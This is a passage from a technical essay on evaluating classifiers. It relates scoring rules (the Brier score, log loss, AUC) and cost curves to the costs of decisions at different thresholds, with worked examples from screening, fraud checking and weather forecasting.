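Suppose the user never learns c, or the information about it is unreliable, and picks a threshold at random between 0 and 1. A negative with score s then has a probability s of getting flagged, and a positive with score s has a probability 1−s of being a miss. If the mean of c is 1/2, the expected loss is

π · (mean of 1−s among positives) + (1−π) · (mean of s among negatives),

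which is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between score and outcome. The distance is never greater than 1, so squaring it can't make it larger, and the Brier score is never above the MAE. For a uniform c, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues read the difference between the two as the gain from having information about the operating condition at the time of use, and using it.

For a calibrated model, the gain is exactly half the MAE. Among cases with score s, a fraction s are positives, whose score differs from their label by 1−s, and the rest are negatives, whose score differs from their label by s. The mean absolute difference is therefore 2s(1−s) and the mean squared difference is s(1−s), so the Brier score is half the MAE. Model A has an MAE of 1/3 and a Brier score of 1/6, and model B has 2/7 and 1/7.

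Learning c saves less when the scores are miscalibrated, because the user applies the right cost to the wrong probabilities. Squaring A's scores happens to leave the MAE at 1/3, but the Brier score is then 1/5, so learning c saves 0.133 instead of 0.167.

But a random threshold is a weak baseline. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call it arguably unrealistic, since users almost always know something about their situation, and suggest treating it as a worst case. Someone who doesn't know c could instead leave the threshold at 1/2. A's loss would then be 0.25, so knowing c would reduce it by 0.083, not 0.167. The smaller figure seems closer to what most people mean by the value of knowing the cost, because few people choose thresholds at random.

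The MAE is also a bad measure for comparing probability forecasts, because a forecaster can lower it by exaggerating. If A's developer rounded every score to 0 or 1, the MAE would fall from 0.333 to 0.25, while the Brier score would rise from 0.167 to 0.25. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that among all powers of the distance between score and outcome, only the square gives forecasters the lowest expected loss when they report the probabilities they believe.

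### Other weights on the costs

The derivation of the Brier score works for any weight w(c). With t = c, the loss for an example with score s is the integral of 2c·w(c) from 0 to s if the example is negative, and the integral of 2(1−c)·w(c) from s to 1 if it is positive. Each choice of w gives a different score for probability forecasts.

All of these scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. A user with cost proportion c should flag a case with true probability p if p is at least c. Reporting p leads every user to the right decision, so no other report can have a lower expected loss at any c, or on average over c. If w is positive everywhere, p is the only best report, since any other report q misleads the users whose c lies between p and q. If all the weight is at c = 1/2, the score is the ordinary error rate. Reporting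 p is still optimal in that case, but other reports can do equally well. For example, when p is 0.8, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same expected loss as a report of 0.8.

In the previous section, A's developer could raise plain accuracy at a threshold of 0.2 by distorting the scores, because the threshold came from one cost ratio and the metric from another. When the same c sets both, distorting the scores can't help.

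**Log loss.** The log loss of a positive with score s is −log s, and that of a negative is −log(1−s). Most people who train classifiers minimise it, though few evaluate with it. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024, and found log loss among the evaluation metrics in under 5%. It is an average of Q with weight

w(c) = 1 / [2c(1−c)].

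For the positive, the integral of 2(1−c)·w(c) from s to 1 is the integral of 1/c, which is −log s.

This weight treats the logarithm of the odds c/(1−c) as uniform. It gives a total weight of 1.10 to values of c from 0.1 to 0.5, 1.20 to values from 0.01 to 0.1, and 1.16 to values from 0.001 to 0.01. The Brier score gives the same three ranges 0.4, 0.09 and 0.009. This may make log loss appealing for rare diseases, where plausible values of c are small, but its total weight is infinite, because every further tenfold step towards 0 adds about 1.15 and the same happens near 1.

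The weights in log loss therefore cannot be rescaled to sum to 1, so log loss is not an expected loss over any probability distribution of costs. It is usually still finite, because the loss at each c shrinks as c approaches 0 or 1. For model A the loss at c is c(1−c), so the loss times the weight is 1/2 at every c and the log loss is 0.5.

The infinite weight matters when a model is certain and wrong. Model B gives its "yes" cases a score of 1, which is correct because it never flags a negative. If one negative in a test set of 1,000 got a "yes", B's Brier score would rise by less than 0.001, but its log loss would become infinite. The log loss penalizes this error so heavily because it counts users who think a false alarm is billions of times as bad as a miss. Such users are rare, although a model that claims certainty should perhaps satisfy them.

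**The Beta family.** Buja and colleagues put the common scores into one family, with weights proportional to

c^(α−1) · (1−c)^(β−1).

When α and β are positive, this is the shape of a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, and the weights can be scaled to sum to 1. When either is zero or negative, the total weight is infinite. Equal values of α and β treat the two errors symmetrically, and raising both concentrates the weight around c = 1/2. The table gives the losses of A and B for several members of this family. The losses can be compared only within a row, because boosting loss and log loss have no natural scale.

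| Score | α | β | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting loss | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0.785 | 0.632 |
| Log loss | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.419 |
| Brier score | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| Weight 6c(1−c) | 2 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.172 |
| Error rate at threshold 1/2 | → ∞ | → ∞ | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| Weight 3(1−c)² | 1 | 3 | 0.150 | 0.159 |

B does better under every symmetric weight. The weight in the last row has a mean c of 0.25, which gives more weight to users who are more concerned about misses, and A does better there. Boosting loss and the error rate treat extreme probabilities very differently, but for these two models that difference matters less than whether the weight puts more emphasis on one type of error.

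Boosting is a training method that adds up many simple rules, each fitted with more attention to the cases that earlier rules got wrong. Buja and colleagues turn its usual training criterion into a loss for probabilities, which assigns √((1−s)/s) to a positive and √(s/(1−s)) to a negative. A positive with a score of 0.01 then has a loss of 9.9, compared with 4.6 under log loss and 0.98 under the Brier score. They regard this emphasis on extremes as a weakness, and think that boosting succeeds in spite of its loss function. With a flexible model the weight hardly matters, since the model can fit the probabilities well everywhere. Fitting a simple model, such as a linear one, to do well at both ends of the cost range can make it do badly at both. They recommend weights with a peak near the costs of interest, but how to choose those weights is a separate problem.

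Buja and colleagues let the costs sum to 1 and give some weights only up to a constant factor. Their weight for squared error is 1, which by the calculation above yields half the squared error. Their weight for boosting yields twice the boosting loss.

### Who proved what

The link between the Brier score and the cost of decisions comes from weather forecasting. In 1966 the meteorologist Allan Murphy considered people who can pay a cost C to protect themselves against bad weather and who suffer a loss L if it comes and they are unprotected. A fruit grower, for example, might pay for heaters on a night when frost threatens. Protection is worthwhile when the probability of bad weather is at least C/L, so this ratio corresponds to c.

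With L set to 1, the grower pays c for protection even when frost comes, and an unprotected frost costs 1. Under a loss that counts only mistakes, these two cases would cost 0 and 1−c, so the grower's expense is higher by c on every frosty night. If c is uniformly distributed, this adds π/2 on average, where π is the share of frosty nights, and the average expense is half the Brier score plus π/2. Murphy worked with gains instead of expenses, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that his formula differs from theirs only by a sign, a factor and a constant that is the same for all forecasts. In 1969 Murphy extended the derivation from uniform costs to the Beta distribution.

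The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts still cites Murphy's 1966 result when it discusses the economic value of its forecasts averaged over all cost-loss ratios. It compares its single high-resolution forecast with its ensemble, a set of many runs that yields probabilities. For users with a very high or very low ratio, the single forecast has no value beyond knowing how often the weather event usually occurs. The ensemble is valuable to a much wider range of users. A yes-or-no forecast can't be adjusted to the user's costs, which is also why model B is no better than flagging everyone when c is below 2/7.

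A second line of work began with exams. In the same year as Murphy's first paper, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, asked how to mark a test on which students state a probability for each answer, so that a student gets the highest expected mark only by being honest. For questions with two possible answers, they derived a necessary and sufficient condition. In the form that Buja and colleagues give it, the penalties must change with the reported probability q as follows:

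- the penalty when the answer is wrong rises at the rate ω(q)·q,
- the penalty when it is right falls at the rate ω(q)·(1−q),

where ω is the same non-negative function in both. If the student's true belief is p, the expected penalty then changes at the rate ω(q)(q − p). It falls as q rises towards p and increases after that, so the best report is p. Any ω will do, which is why they could describe the supply of such marking schemes as virtually inexhaustible.

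Adding up these rates from 0 to s and from s to 1 gives the same integrals as before, with ω(c) in place of 2w(c). But Shuford and colleagues were describing a method of marking, which did not require ω to be a weight on costs. According to Flores and colleagues, in 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage interpreted the variable of integration as a rate of substitution, which is roughly the price at which a person would exchange a guaranteed payment for one that depends on the event.

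Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, recognised that the integral runs over simple two-way decisions with different cost ratios. The argument above shows that averages of cost-weighted error are proper, and he proved the converse, that essentially every proper scoring rule is such an average. His version does not need the smoothness that the exam-marking condition requires, so it also covers weights concentrated at a single c, such as the one that gives the error rate. He applied the method to weather forecasts and adapted it to the question of which of two forecasters will do better in the future.

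Schervish's result means that anyone who picks a proper score also picks cost weights, which set how much each kind of user counts, even if they chose log loss for its links with information theory or the Brier score for its simplicity. The theorem does not show which weights are right. Philosophers who study the accuracy of beliefs have also taken an interest in it. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof under some restrictive assumptions and extends the result from probabilities of events to estimates of quantities in general.

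### Likelihood ratios in speaker recognition

Engineers who build systems to recognise people by voice reached a similar result that also accounts for prevalence. A bank that checks callers and a police force that searches wiretaps may use the same system, but they expect very different shares of matching voices and have different error costs. A score that suits one is therefore of little use for the other.

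The tool for this is the skew, z. If scores are probabilities for a population in which the two classes are equally common, the best rule is to flag a case when its score is at least z. In the MASAI example, z was about 0.80, which is the score a woman with a 3% risk would have on this balanced scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that if the threshold t equals z and z is uniformly distributed, the expected loss is the balanced Brier score, the average of the Brier scores of the two classes. Applying t = z to ordinary probabilities would mean recalling only women with a risk above 80%, so users need to know which kind of score a model produces.

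Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez made the corresponding argument for log loss in *Application-Independent Evaluation of Speaker Detection* (2006). They want a system to report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recorded speech is if the two voices belong to the same person than if they don't. A user works out z from the local prevalence and costs, and accepts the match when the ratio is at least z/(1−z). Their metric, C_llr, averages the cost of the resulting decisions over all log-odds of the skew. It equals the log loss on balanced classes, in bits. A system that always reports a ratio of 1, which gives no information, scores 1. A would score 0.72 and B 0.60.

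They also split the metric much as Murphy and others split the Brier score. They recalibrate the system on the test data with the best order-preserving function, then attribute the loss that remains to poor discrimination and the loss that recalibration removed to poor calibration. An engineer can then tell whether a system needs better features or only a better mapping from its raw scores to likelihood ratios, and the mapping is usually much easier to fix.

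## Setting the threshold by rank: AUC

A fraud team that can check 200 card payments a day sorts the day's payments by score and checks the top 200. The threshold is whatever score the 200th payment has. The team has little use for probabilities or likelihood ratios, because rescaling the scores doesn't change which payments it checks as long as the order stays the same.

### A fixed quota

Let r be the share of cases that the team flags, and M the share of all cases that are positives it misses. The positives it catches make up π − M of all cases, so the false positives make up r − (π − M). The loss is then

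Q = 2[ c(M + r − π) + (1−c)M ] = 2M + 2c(r − π).

The cost proportion c appears only in the last term, which is the same for every model. At a given quota, replacing one false positive with a true positive also removes one false negative. The costs of these two errors always sum to 2, so the model that finds more positives is better, whatever the value of c.

Flores and colleagues make the same argument using counts. If the team flags K cases and finds TP of the P positives, its cost is cK + (1−c)P − TP. People usually report precision at K, which is TP/K, or recall at K, which is TP/P. Both are proportional to TP when K and the dataset are fixed, so they rank models exactly as the cost does.

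Models A and B score the same 1,000 cases, half of them positive. B gives all its "no" cases the same score, so a team that has run out of "yes" cases picks among the rest at random.

| Cases flagged | Positives found by A | Positives found by B | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 255 | 300 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 375 | 357 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
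| 700 | 455 | 414 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

B is better for teams that can flag up to about 430 cases, and A is better for larger quotas.

### A random quota

Now suppose we don't know the quota when we compare the models, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. To average the loss, we need the average of M. Cutting a sorted list at a random place amounts to drawing a case at random and using its score as the threshold. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) first derived the result this way in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*.

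With probability π the drawn case is positive. On average half of the positives score below it, and the team misses those. With probability 1−π the drawn case is negative. By the definition of the AUC, the share of positives below it is then 1−AUC on average. The average of M is therefore

π²/2 + π(1−π)(1−AUC).

If the quota is unrelated to the costs and c has a mean of 1/2, the term 2c(r − π) averages 1/2 − π. Adding twice the average of M gives

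L = π(1−π)(1−2AUC) + 1/2.

This is 0.333 for A and 0.350 for B. With balanced classes, it ranges from 1/4 for a perfect ranking to 3/4 for one that ranks every positive below every negative.

If the mean of c is some other number m, only the term 2m(1/2 − π) changes, and it does not depend on the model. A user with a random quota should therefore pick the model with the highest AUC under any cost distribution. The first version of the theorem covered only uniform costs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues thank the statistician David Hand, the best-known critic of the AUC, for suggesting the generalisation. Hand objects that the AUC weights costs differently for each model, an argument that assumes users always choose the best threshold.

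Over the same random draw of the cutoff, FPR averages (1−π)/2 + π(1−AUC) and FNR averages π/2 + (1−π)(1−AUC). Balanced accuracy therefore averages 1/4 + AUC/2 at any prevalence π.

On a finite test set the expected loss is slightly different, because n cases without ties allow n+1 cuts, including the ones that flag every case or none. Flach and colleagues give an example with five perfectly ranked cases, where the expected loss is 7/24 instead of 1/4. With 1,000 cases the difference is about 0.0002.

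### A quota that follows the cost

A user who knows c can do better than a random quota by flagging more cases when misses are expensive. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues study the simplest such rule, which is to flag a share 1−c of the cases. If c is uniform, so is the share flagged, and M has the same average as before. But r and c now move in opposite directions, and 2c(r − π) averages 1/3 − π, because the average of 2c(1−c) is 1/3. The expected loss is

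L = π(1−π)(1−2AUC) + 1/3.

The constants 1/2 and 1/3 are both averages of 2cr, twice the product of the cost proportion and the share flagged. The quality of the model doesn't enter into this product, so knowing the cost is worth 1/6 to a user with an excellent model and to one with a useless model. (Anyone copying the rule from a paper should check which error c refers to. A user who gets it the wrong way round, and flags a share c, has a constant of 2/3.)

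As with the mean absolute error, a random choice is a weak baseline. A user who doesn't know c could always flag half the cases. With balanced classes and a perfect ranking, that user would make no errors, while the user who matches the quota to the cost would have an expected loss of 1/12.

The 1/12 arises because a quota that differs from the share of positives forces errors. False positives minus misses always equals r − π. When c is 0.25, the rule flags 75% of cases although only 50% are positive. Even a perfect ranking then produces false positives in 25% of cases, and the loss is 0.125. In *Technical Note* (2011), Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri plot this loss against c and find that the rule makes the best choice only at c = 0, 1/2 and 1.

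At other prevalences the loss divides into

[ 1/3 − π(1−π) ] + 2π(1−π)(1−AUC).

The bracketed term is the loss that the quota causes even when the ranking is perfect. The rest is the probability that two randomly drawn cases belong to different classes and are ranked in the wrong order. In *ROC Curves in Cost Space* (2013), Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri likewise separate the loss due to the threshold rule from the loss due to ranking. They measure the ranking loss by the Kendall tau distance, which counts wrongly ordered pairs.

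With balanced classes, a model that orders cases at random has an expected loss of 1/3 under the share-matched rule. Ignoring the model and flagging everyone when c is below 1/2, and no one otherwise, has an expected loss of 1/4. For balanced classes, the share-matched rule therefore beats using no model only when the AUC is above 2/3. The decision tree from the first section is barely above this, with an AUC of 0.671.

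Naive Bayes shows the main attraction of using ranks. Its loss is 0.328 when users take its scores as probabilities and 0.188 when they use only the order, with no recalibration or new data. According to Flores and colleagues, this is partly why the AUC became popular in machine learning. Radar engineers developed ROC curves after the Second World War, and the curves reached radiology by way of psychology. In radiology, Hanley and McNeil set out the ranking interpretation of the area in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*. Machine learning researchers adopted the AUC when popular methods such as naive Bayes gave badly miscalibrated scores, because it let them report how well those methods ranked cases.

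### Two rules, two winners

Under the share-matched rule, A has an expected loss of 0.167 and B has one of 0.183. When users set t = c instead, A's expected loss is still 0.167, but B's falls to 0.143. A has the better AUC, which matches the ranking under the share-matched rule, and B has the better Brier score, which matches the ranking under t = c.

| c | Share flagged under the quota | Loss of A, either rule | Loss of B, t = c | Loss of B, quota |
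|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

A's scores are uniformly distributed over all cases, so a share 1−c of them lie above c and the two rules make the same decisions. B labels 30% of cases "yes", so a quota of 30% fits it exactly and any other quota does harm. At c = 0.5 the user has to flag another 20% of cases from the "no" group, where only two in seven are positive. At c = 0.9 the user can flag only 10% and misses two thirds of the certain positives.

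So a test like B, which gives a clear result for some cases but can't separate the rest, is at a disadvantage when someone else decides how many cases to flag. A user who can stop after the "yes" cases gets the test's full benefit.

### Evenly spaced scores

A's two losses coincide because its scores are evenly spread. Suppose a developer replaces every score with its rank, scaled so that the lowest-ranked case gets 0 and the highest 1. With many cases, a share 1−c of the new scores lies above any c, so setting t = c is the same as flagging a share 1−c. The expected losses must then be equal, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that

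Brier score = π(1−π)(1−2AUC) + 1/3.

We can also check this directly. The Brier score is the mean of (s − y)², which equals the mean of s² − 2sy + y because y is 0 or 1. For evenly spread scores, the mean of s² is 1/3, and the mean of y is π. The mean of sy is π times the average rank of a positive, meaning the average share of all cases ranked below it. This share equals π/2 + (1−π)AUC. Substituting these means gives the formula.

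The AUC therefore gives the same information as a Brier score computed on ranks. For A, whose scores already equal their ranks, the formula gives 1/6 (0.167), which is its ordinary Brier score. For B, replacing scores with ranks (and ordering ties at random) raises the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.183. When A's developer squared the scores, the Brier score rose to 0.200, and converting them to ranks would return it to 0.167.

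Converting scores to ranks helps when the ranks are better probabilities than the original scores, as with naive Bayes, and hurts when they are worse. Ranks are rarely good probabilities because they average 1/2, so they can be calibrated only if half the cases are positive. In a screening programme where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, the woman in the middle of the ranking would get a score of 0.5.

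### Which decisions work like quotas

Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that people can make one case at a time from decisions tied together by a fixed budget, such as the allocation of intensive care beds. For budgeted decisions, they recommend precision or recall at K when K is known, and the AUC when K varies. Tax inspections, content moderation queues and sales call lists are also budgeted decisions, because the number of cases staff can handle is fixed before anyone sees the scores.

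In a 2013 paper on when the AUC is a suitable measure, Hand and Anagnostopoulos criticise its use where each case is classified solely on its own data. Classification under a quota doesn't fit that description, because whether a patient gets the last bed, for example, depends on who else is waiting.

Many decisions about medical or financial risk are made case by case, without a quota. The German and Swedish screening programmes recall a woman because her own mammogram looks suspicious, and they can recall more women in a month with more suspicious mammograms. A bank's software can block any number of payments. A court deciding on preventive custody shouldn't release someone because the other defendants that day were more dangerous.

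A limited budget usually sets only a maximum number of cases to flag. Flores and colleagues note that metrics based on the top K assume that more than K people would benefit from being flagged. If a hospital has ten free intensive care beds and six patients who need one, doctors leave the other four empty. A model's precision at 10 would then be at most 0.6, because it includes four admissions that nobody would make. A sensible rule under a cap is to flag cases with a risk of at least c until the places run out, which requires probabilities as well as a ranking. Filling every place makes sense when spare capacity has no other use. For example, fraud investigators who are already on shift can check a doubtful payment at almost no extra cost, so c is close to 0 until their time runs out.

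Even where a real quota exists, using the AUC means assuming that every quota from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which is hard to believe of any actual team. If a team can review between 0% and 30% of cases, and every share in that range is equally likely, it finds on average 150 positives per 1,000 cases with B and 135 with A. The AUC favours A because of how A orders cases that this team will never reach. The average number of positives found over the plausible quotas would be a better basis for the choice. It takes little more work to calculate and still needs no information about costs.

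The share-matched rule is harder to defend as a description of what people do. It is right that an organisation that fears misses will tend to hire more reviewers, but the amount of review it prescribes is arbitrary because it does not depend on how many positives there are. In the MASAI trial, with c = 0.03, a clinic following the rule would recall 97% of women when fewer than 1% have cancer. Even if the clinic caught every cancer, its loss would be 0.058, about 15 times that of AI-supported reading and four times that of recalling nobody.

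Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give a version for skew that takes prevalence into account. The user sets the threshold so that the average of TPR and FPR is 1−z. For uniform skews, the expected loss is then (1−2AUC)/4 + 1/3 at any prevalence. In the MASAI example, 1−z is about 0.20. Even if a clinic recalled no healthy women, this rule would limit it to catching 39% of cancers, whereas AI-supported reading caught 80.5%.

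Both versions seem to be fallbacks for people who trust a model's ranking but not its scores and can't check where the best threshold lies. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend the AUC in roughly that situation. When the scores are good probabilities, they recommend setting t = c and comparing models by the Brier score.

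## Choosing the best threshold for every cost: cost curves

Someone with labelled data can check where the best threshold lies. For each cost proportion c, they compute the loss at every possible cutoff and keep the cutoff with the lowest:

T(c) = the t that minimises Q(t; c).

On the same data, no other rule that turns c into a threshold can have a lower loss.

### The ROC convex hull

Each threshold gives one point on the ROC plot, and two points have the same loss when the line joining them has slope

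(TPR₂ − TPR₁) / (FPR₂ − FPR₁) = c(1−π) / [(1−c)π] = z/(1−z).

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, call these iso-performance lines. With five negatives for every positive, the lines have slope 5 if the two errors cost the same, and slope 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm. Among lines of the same slope, those closer to the top left have lower loss. The best threshold is therefore at the first point that a line of the right slope touches as it moves down from the top left corner.

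This also works when costs are only roughly known. If a false alarm costs between $10 and $20 and a miss between $200 and $250, the slope in the same example is between 1/5 and 1/2. The uncertainty matters only if lines with slopes in that range touch different models.

The points that an iso-performance line can touch first are the corners of the ROC convex hull, which is shaped like a rubber band stretched over the top of all the points from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A point below the hull lies under a segment joining two corners. Whatever the slope of the iso-performance line through that point, at least one of the two corners lies above the line and so has a lower loss. A threshold whose point lies below the hull is therefore not the best one at any cost or prevalence.

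The hull can cover several models. B has one useful point, (0, 0.6). The hull runs from there in a straight line to (0.36, 0.84), the point on A's curve for a threshold of 0.4, and then follows A's curve to (1, 1). The straight part has slope 2/3, which corresponds to c = 0.4, where the loss curves of A and B cross. Using A when c is below 0.4 and B when it is above gives an expected loss of 0.131 for a uniform c, compared with 0.167 for A alone and 0.143 for B alone.

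At the usual default threshold of 1/2, A gives the point (0.25, 0.75). This point lies just under the straight part of the hull, so it is never the best choice for someone who also has B, even though neither neighbouring corner is better on both kinds of error.

Provost and Fawcett show that a user can also reach the points between two corners by choosing at random which of the two classifiers to apply to each case. This helps when a team can check only a fixed number of cases. Suppose it can check 400 of 1,000 cases, of which 500 are positive. Used alone, A finds 320 positives and B finds about 329. If the team sends a random third of the cases to A with a threshold of 0.4 and the rest to B, on average it flags 400 cases and finds 340 positives.

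### From points to lines

It is hard to read a loss off an ROC plot, because the loss depends on the slope of a line that isn't drawn. Drummond and Holte (2006), in *Cost Curves*, plot the loss itself against the operating condition. With the skew z on the horizontal axis, the loss at a fixed threshold is

FNR + z(FPR − FNR),

which is a straight line from FNR at z = 0 to FPR at z = 1. (Their own axis is 1 − z, so their plots are mirror images of the ones described here.) Each point on the ROC plot becomes a line on the cost plot. The cost curve is the lower envelope of these lines, meaning the lowest line at each z.

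The conversion also works in the other direction. An ROC line with slope S that meets the vertical axis at height h becomes the point

z = S/(1+S), loss = (1−h)(1−z).

Each segment of the hull becomes a corner of the cost curve, and each corner of the hull becomes a segment. For example, the straight part of the hull of A and B has S = 2/3 and h = 0.6, so it becomes the corner at z = 0.4, loss = 0.24, where the line for B crosses the line for A thresholded at 0.4.

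For model A, each threshold t gives the line c(1−t)² + (1−c)t². This line touches the curve c(1−c) at c = t and lies above it elsewhere, so the lower envelope is the same loss curve A had when users set t = c.

Flagging no one and flagging everyone give the two diagonals 1−z and z. A model is useful only where its cost curve lies below both, which Drummond and Holte call its operating range. They approximately repeated a published experiment from 1999 that compared decision trees trained on sonar data at cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. At ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, all of the trees were outside their operating range, so none of them should have been used at those costs. The original tables of costs didn't make this obvious.

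### Pooling scores that are out of order

Suppose a test set has ten card payments, five of them fraudulent. From the highest score to the lowest, the payments are

fraud, fraud, legitimate, fraud, fraud, legitimate, legitimate, fraud, legitimate, legitimate.

There are 11 places to cut this list, but only three of them are ever the best choice for c strictly between 0 and 1:

| Payments flagged | FPR | FNR | Loss | Best when c is |
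|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6c | below 1/3 |
| Top 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Top 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6(1−c) | above 2/3 |

The area under this cost curve is 1/30 + 1/15 + 1/30 = 0.133.

Isotonic regression, the recalibration method from the Brier score section, gives the same three cuts. It first gives each fraud a probability of 1 and each legitimate payment a probability of 0. Wherever a payment has a higher probability than the one ranked just above it, the method pools the two and gives both their average, repeating this until nothing is out of order. Here this produces four groups, in which the top two payments get 1, the next three get 2/3, the next three get 1/3, and the last two get 0. The best cut changes at cost proportions of 1/3 and 2/3, which are the probabilities of the two middle groups.

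Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) prove in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that the ROC curve of the pooled scores is always the convex hull of the original curve. In the example, pooling raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.88. The pooled scores are also calibrated on the data used to fit them, because each group's score is its share of positives.

The area under the cost curve follows from this. Take a group in which a share p of the cases are positive. Flagging the group costs 2c(1−p) per case and leaving it alone costs 2(1−c)p, so flagging is better when c is below p. Because p increases from group to group, a single threshold can make the better choice for all groups at once. Averaged over a uniform c, the cost per case is

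∫₀ᵖ 2c(1−p) dc + ∫ₚ¹ 2(1−c)p dc = p²(1−p) + p(1−p)² = p(1−p).

The mean of p(1−p) over all cases is the refinement loss. For the ten payments it is (3 · 2/9 + 3 · 2/9)/10 = 0.133, the same as the area. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected loss with the best threshold and a uniform c equals the refinement loss of the model after pooling. Hand's H-measure rescales this kind of area, using a different cost distribution.

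A calibrated model has nothing to pool and no calibration loss, so its best-threshold loss equals its Brier score, as it does for A and B. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that, for users who set t = c, pooling an uncalibrated model's scores never raises the loss at any cost c on the data used for the recalibration.

### Naive Bayes and the decision tree again

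The table adds the best-threshold rule to the earlier comparison of naive Bayes and the decision tree. The last row matches the losses left after the best recalibration, as the result above implies. All losses are for a uniform c.

| Threshold rule | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1/2 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Share of cases matched to c | 0.188 | 0.248 |
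| Best for each c | 0.095 | 0.209 |

Naive Bayes is ahead with the best thresholds, as it is under the share-matched rule, because both rules use only the order of the scores. The classes in this dataset are about equally common, so naive Bayes does no better than a coin toss at a threshold of 1/2. The tree's scores are decent probabilities, but they take only a few different values. Better thresholds can't separate cases with the same score, so the tree gains little from them.

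With the best thresholds, expected loss is about 16% lower for the tree and about 62% lower for naive Bayes than the 0.25 from ignoring the model.

Naive Bayes's loss of 0.095 is surprisingly low for its AUC of 0.791. A test like B, which flags some positives without any false alarms and can't separate the remaining cases, would need an AUC of 0.88 to have the same loss. Naive Bayes has this loss at a lower AUC because its ROC curve has deep dents, where long stretches of its ranking are out of order, and the hull cuts across them. These stretches lower the AUC, but a user with the best thresholds never puts a cutoff inside one.

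Some of the rules have a fixed order that holds for every model. With a uniform c,

best threshold ≤ threshold equal to c ≤ random threshold,

best threshold ≤ share matched to c < random share.

Earlier sections showed that using c is never worse than choosing at random. No other rule can beat the best threshold on the same data, so it comes first in both lines, and its loss is never higher than the error rate at any fixed threshold.

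Neither setting t = c nor matching the share is always better than the other, as naive Bayes and the tree show. A fixed threshold can also beat both. If a model gives every positive a score of 0.6 and every negative 0.4, a threshold of 1/2 makes no errors. Setting t = c has a loss of 0.16, because users with c below 0.4 flag everyone and users with c above 0.6 flag no one. Matching the share has a loss of 1/12. Only the best-threshold rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as the others, and only on the data used to choose the thresholds.

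### Why users rarely reach the best-threshold loss

A threshold that is best on one sample may not be best on the next, because its advantage is partly luck. If a model's scores are pure noise and the classes are equally common, no choice of thresholds can have an expected loss below 0.25 on new cases. But in a sample of two positives and two negatives, the noise can put the cases in six orders, and the areas under the six cost curves are 0, 0.125, 0.167, 0.167, 0.25 and 0.25. The average is 0.16, so the useless model appears to reduce the loss by about a third.

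For n cases in random order, the average area is

π(1−π) · [1 − (H − 1)/(n − 1)], where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

With balanced classes this is 0.239 for 100 cases and 0.248 for 1,000. On new cases, the thresholds tuned to noise would have a loss about as far above 0.25 as these figures are below it. Luck therefore makes little difference for a single model and a large test set, and it can't explain the gap between 0.095 and 0.209. It matters more on small samples, or when the hull covers many models, each of which could do well by chance on the same data.

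Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out other problems besides luck. In cross-validation, each fold can give different thresholds, and recalibration can make the scores worse if the validation set is much smaller than the training set or drawn from a different population. They also cite experiments in which isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling when data were scarce. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the scores, so a few odd cases can't change it much. In the example, isotonic regression gave the top two payments a fraud probability of 1 based on those two cases alone.

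Berta and colleagues are more optimistic about isotonic regression. On forest cover data, they compared it with a method that also groups scores but can change the order of the cases. With many groups, the other method overfitted the calibration data and its log loss on the test data rose. Isotonic regression stopped adding groups at about the point where the test loss was lowest. Keeping the order seems to prevent most overfitting when there are plenty of data, though they had to smooth the group averages to keep the log loss finite.

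Trusting the scores to set the threshold can be much worse. Drummond and Holte trained naive Bayes on the sonar data and set the threshold from the operating condition alone. The loss was close to the cost curve only in a narrow range around z = 0.55. When z was below 0.3 or above 0.8, users would have done considerably better by ignoring the model.

Still, that rule doesn't use the test labels, so its measured loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss users will get in the same population. The best-threshold rule uses the test labels to choose its thresholds, which in effect makes them training data, and Drummond and Holte say that an unbiased figure requires another round of testing on fresh data. They add that a fair comparison of two learning methods would first find the best training set and settings for each method at each operating condition. Giving both methods the same training set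 can handicap one of them, since the class balance that suits one may not suit the other.

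## Whether AUC judges each model by different costs

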